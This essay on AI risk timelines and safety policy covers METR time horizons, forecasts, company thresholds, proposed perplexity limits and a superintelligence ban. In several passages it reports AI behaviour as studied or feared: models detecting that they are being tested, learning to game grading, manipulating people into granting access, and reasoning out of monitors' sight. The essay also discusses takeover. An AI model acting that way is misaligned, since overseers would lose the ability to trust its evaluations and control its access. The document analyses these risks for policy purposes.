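Industry leaders, including Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, called for slower development. METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but most of the acceleration came before the call, so it doesn't show whether the company meant it. Some employees were not persuaded, including David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. TheZvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that he resigned in October and said the companies were not nearly careful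 enough.

Regulators followed a similar pattern after the flash crash. Within weeks the SEC introduced "circuit breakers", which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. Wider reforms took much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) reports that four years later the SEC was still working on a proposal to make more high-speed trading firms register.

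So far, visible failures have led to quick repairs and much slower changes to the rules. This is better than Kendiukhov predicts, but it isn't enough to support Garriga-Alonso's argument, because repairs to one model help with the next only if the next fails in a similar way.

Developers can sometimes take precautions based on what tests show a model can do, before anyone has used it to cause a disaster. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models, which it had in February but did not release generally until June. Amodei says the company used the time to strengthen its safeguards and let selected partners repair their software, and that it probably gave up much of its lead over competitors by waiting.

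### Whether precautions carry over to stronger systems

Limits on what a system can access should carry over fairly well. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the tools and permissions that its task requires, and taking special care where one failure could spread to other systems. A model without access to a power grid can't switch the grid off, whether the danger comes from an error, hostile goals or a criminal's instructions. These limits also protect against malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to continue even if researchers solve alignment.

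But people have to keep the limits in place despite pressure to loosen them. A more capable model is more useful with more access, so its owners have a reason to grant that access. Stix and colleagues also warn that an advanced system might manipulate people into granting it. Trading pauses don't face this problem because trading programs cannot argue for an exception.

Methods that depend on people judging an AI's work are less likely to carry over to more capable systems. In 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing methods would not work on superintelligence. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike now hopes to solve an easier problem first, by building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy.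 That AI could then help align its successors. The plan depends on the weaker system having good enough judgement, the ability that AI agents most obviously lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

Tests also go out of date. OpenAI warns that new models may detect that a test environment is artificial even if the previous generation did not, because better models are better at spotting inconsistencies. Developers can make the tests more realistic, but they learn that a test has stopped working only if they can tell when a model has detected that it is being tested.

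## From capability trends to the date of serious risk

Better tests and precautions help only if they are ready before AI can cause a catastrophe, which may be years before or after the first AGI. One forecaster might expect human-level AI in 2040 but think AI will be able to help cause a catastrophe by 2028, while another expects human-level AI in 2032 but no serious danger until 2036. The first forecaster thinks people have eight fewer years to prepare, despite expecting AGI later. To estimate when risk becomes serious from a date for AGI, we also need to know whether AI will become dangerous before or after it reaches human level.

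### Three possible orders

If AI becomes dangerous before it reaches human level, anyone who plans to be ready when AGI arrives will be late. Observers would first see an AI with one dangerous ability and obvious faults elsewhere, such as one that hacks expertly but can't load a washing machine. Many would take the faults as evidence that danger was still far off. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra is the kind of sign to expect, though a dangerous skill might also exist for years without leading to a catastrophe. The advantage of this order is that if people survive the first disaster, they have until AI reaches human level to act on what they learned.

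If danger comes at about human level through rapid self-improvement, the first signs would appear inside AI companies, where research would go faster and people would lead less of it. The public might notice little, because a company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it. Very little time would remain once these signs appeared. If research went ten times as fast, 14 months of progress would take about six weeks. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. We would expect this early in such a speed-up, but also if the speed-up were about to level off.

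If danger comes only well above human level, people would see AI do most professional work, and probably raise economic growth, before it could cause a catastrophe. They might have years to prepare, with help from AI as able as human safety researchers. But this is true only if takeoff is slow and no single superhuman ability is enough to cause a catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, AI might go from human level to well above it in only weeks, so people would have no more warning than from rapid self-improvement at human level.

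Whether serious risk comes before or after human-level AI can depend on the catastrophe. Criminals might be able to engineer an epidemic with AI's help before AI reaches human level, while a takeover by AI alone might require far more than human ability. People can also change which comes first by strengthening their defences or handing more control to AI.

### From one-month tasks to one-year tasks

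METR's time horizons offer a rough way to turn an order into dates. Suppose AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe when it can do half of all one-month tasks, and reaches human level when it can do half of all one-year tasks. A month is about 167 hours of skilled work and a year about 2,000, so the number of doublings between them is

log₂(2,000/167) ≈ 3.6

The gap is 14 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and 25 months if it doubles every seven. METR's trend since 2023 is close to the faster rate, and its trend since 2019 is close to the slower one. If we start from the 16 hours that Claude Mythos Preview reached in May 2026, the dates are:

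| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks (danger) | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| One-year tasks (human level) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |

Both placements are guesses. Nobody has shown that any catastrophe resembles a month-long software project. A large attack might break down into many short jobs for many copies of a model, in which case the ability to do one-day tasks could be enough. The best models passed that point in early 2026 without causing a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence against the possibility, since a catastrophe also requires that a person or an AI tries to cause one or makes a terrible mistake. The attack might instead depend on laboratory work or politics, where AI is much worse than at programming.

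One-year tasks are no better as a definition of human level. A year's work is usually hundreds of small jobs, plus what the person learns from them, rather than one 2,000-hour job. And if AI's horizon in some essential field were a tenth as long as in software, catching up would take another 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months.

The required success rate matters almost as much as the length of the task. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was almost eleven times as long at 50% success as at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If that ratio stays the same, and a catastrophe requires 80% success on one-month tasks while human level requires only 50% on one-year tasks, the gap between serious risk and human level shrinks from 14–25 months to three to five weeks. If an attacker can try many times and needs only one success, a lower success rate is enough, so serious risk begins earlier.

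The doubling time may also change. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. The total falls to 21 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and rises to 38 if each takes 10% more. AI might also pass the one-month mark without anyone being able to confirm it, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues report.

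### What current forecasts date

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones separately. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of them, the "Automated Coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group's next update shortened its timelines only slightly.

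An Automated Coder might not be able to choose good experiments, so it could arrive well before the self-improvement threshold. It is also far from superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) forecasts as a separate milestone.

The forecasts depend heavily on a few assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's own model has eight parameters and predicts the automation of 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, a milestone much closer to the self-improvement threshold than the Automated Coder is.

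In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. The equivalent date for fully automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so much of the 69-year difference must come from how people think about the two questions, which shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. The survey came before most of the progress described in earlier sections, and its dates are probably too late.

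Paul Christiano's warning is about AI takeover rather than AI reaching human level. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he thought there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

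| Forecast | Event | Date | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI more valuable to a company than all its human programmers | median of mid-2028 | a step towards the self-improvement threshold |
| METR's simple model | 99% automation of AI research and development | about 2032 | the self-improvement threshold |
| Surveyed researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | even chance by 2047 | human level |
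| Surveyed researchers | Full automation of every occupation | even chance by 2116 | human level |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "high risk" by late 2029 | the danger threshold |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a "high risk" can be below 50%. Someone could give a 25% chance of takeover by late 2029 and still have a median date of 2033 for human-level AI. They might think that takeover requires less than human-level ability, or that human-level AI could arrive well before 2033. A takeover can happen only after AI becomes capable of it, so Christiano's warning implies a substantial chance that AI will cross the danger threshold before 2029.

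Even a single person's views may not fit on a scale from short to long timelines. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forum version of the AI Futures post, at first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They then checked their numbers and found that they expected the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did, but expected AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything later than Lifland did. The commenter would therefore expect danger sooner than Lifland if it comes from automated programming, but later if it requires expert ability at nearly everything.

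Even if the researchers in the 2023 survey and the AI Futures Project agreed on every definition, their forecasts would still differ by many years. But a forecast does little to help decide when to have precautions ready unless it is paired with a view about which ability makes AI dangerous.

### Thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies base their main safety thresholds on particular dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, rather than on human parity. Some of these thresholds are well below the level of a human expert. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, even if neither the model nor the person could create one alone.

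All three of the largest American developers have a threshold for AI research, but they define it differently. In their 2025 policies, these were:

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress in one year equal to two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
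| Google DeepMind (automation) | AI that can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost |

Anthropic measured progress in "effective" computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in efficiency. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35²).

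AI can greatly speed up research without doing all of it, so Anthropic's threshold and the second of OpenAI's two tests could be met while people still did work that AI could not. Google DeepMind's automation threshold requires AI to do everything a research team does, but the company has a separate threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated progress. Even full automation of these teams would not require AI to do unrelated jobs, such as teaching small children or repairing boilers.

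METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace does not show whether the company has crossed a threshold like its 2025 one. METR measured progress by test scores rather than effective compute, and used a more recent period as its baseline.

Thresholds for specific abilities suit a world in which danger comes early, but they can miss an ability nobody has listed, or a weak system that people have put in charge of something important. They can also apply too late. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman says that threshold policies focused mainly on the release of finished models. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, when no customer was using the models involved. OpenAI now also writes a safety case, an argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make its most advanced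 models much more capable.

### Limits on general ability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Their first principle is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and that these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Their second is that developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

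Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports models' scores on OpenAI's own code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the right token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

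Pachocki's best argument for this measure is that it could warn of abilities nobody is testing for. Earlier improvements brought fluent conversation, then useful step-by-step reasoning, then advanced mathematics and hacking, and nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. He expects more surprises at around 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks AI might produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. A shared limit might therefore be most useful against rapid self-improvement. But he did not propose a first limit or a date for one, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

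Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using perplexity, or pretraining loss, as a limit. The first is that it misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

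| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki himself lists this weakness. The limit could have failed in this way for a long time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over that period, the longest time horizon of any OpenAI model grew from minutes to hours. If the danger threshold had been at one-hour tasks, a limit just below GPT-4's score would have given no warning.

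Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its score gets worse but its abilities don't. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could have any level of ability.

The third objection is that companies would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models misbehave. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Anthropic's larger models also do slightly better on automated tests for misalignment, though they are better at detecting that they are being tested. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining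 can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves people less to monitor.

Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress by comparing 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He modelled each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast as the 13.3 points for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. If time horizons slowed in proportion, the time models take to progress from one-month to one-year tasks would grow from 14–25 months to 28–48 months. Ivanov warns that the leading companies' models may behave differently, especially if a limit led those companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

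A limit on perplexity would therefore give people more time, but it could miss an early danger completely. It wouldn't catch a model that learns to hack through reinforcement learning, or a biological design program that doesn't predict text. The broader Altman–Brockman limit on how far AI may surpass people has a similar gap, because it applies only above human level. Their proposal covers earlier dangers only if its first threshold is low enough and the safeguards it requires address misuse as well as monitoring.

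Kaplan would track more than perplexity, including a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall ability is also a poor guide to early danger. If an index averaged 40 tests equally, a model could go from 0% to 100% on the only hacking test and gain just 2.5 points. Measuring evasion and research speed-up would help guard against a takeover or rapid self-improvement, but would do less to reveal that a model could help a terrorist.

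Congress is considering a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence. The precursor rule matters most if serious danger comes before superintelligence, since a ban on superintelligence alone would then take effect too late. But the rule could miss a system that is dangerous without being a step towards superintelligence, such as a narrow program that helps people design a virus. A list of traits broad enough to cover every such program would probably also outlaw a lot of harmless AI.
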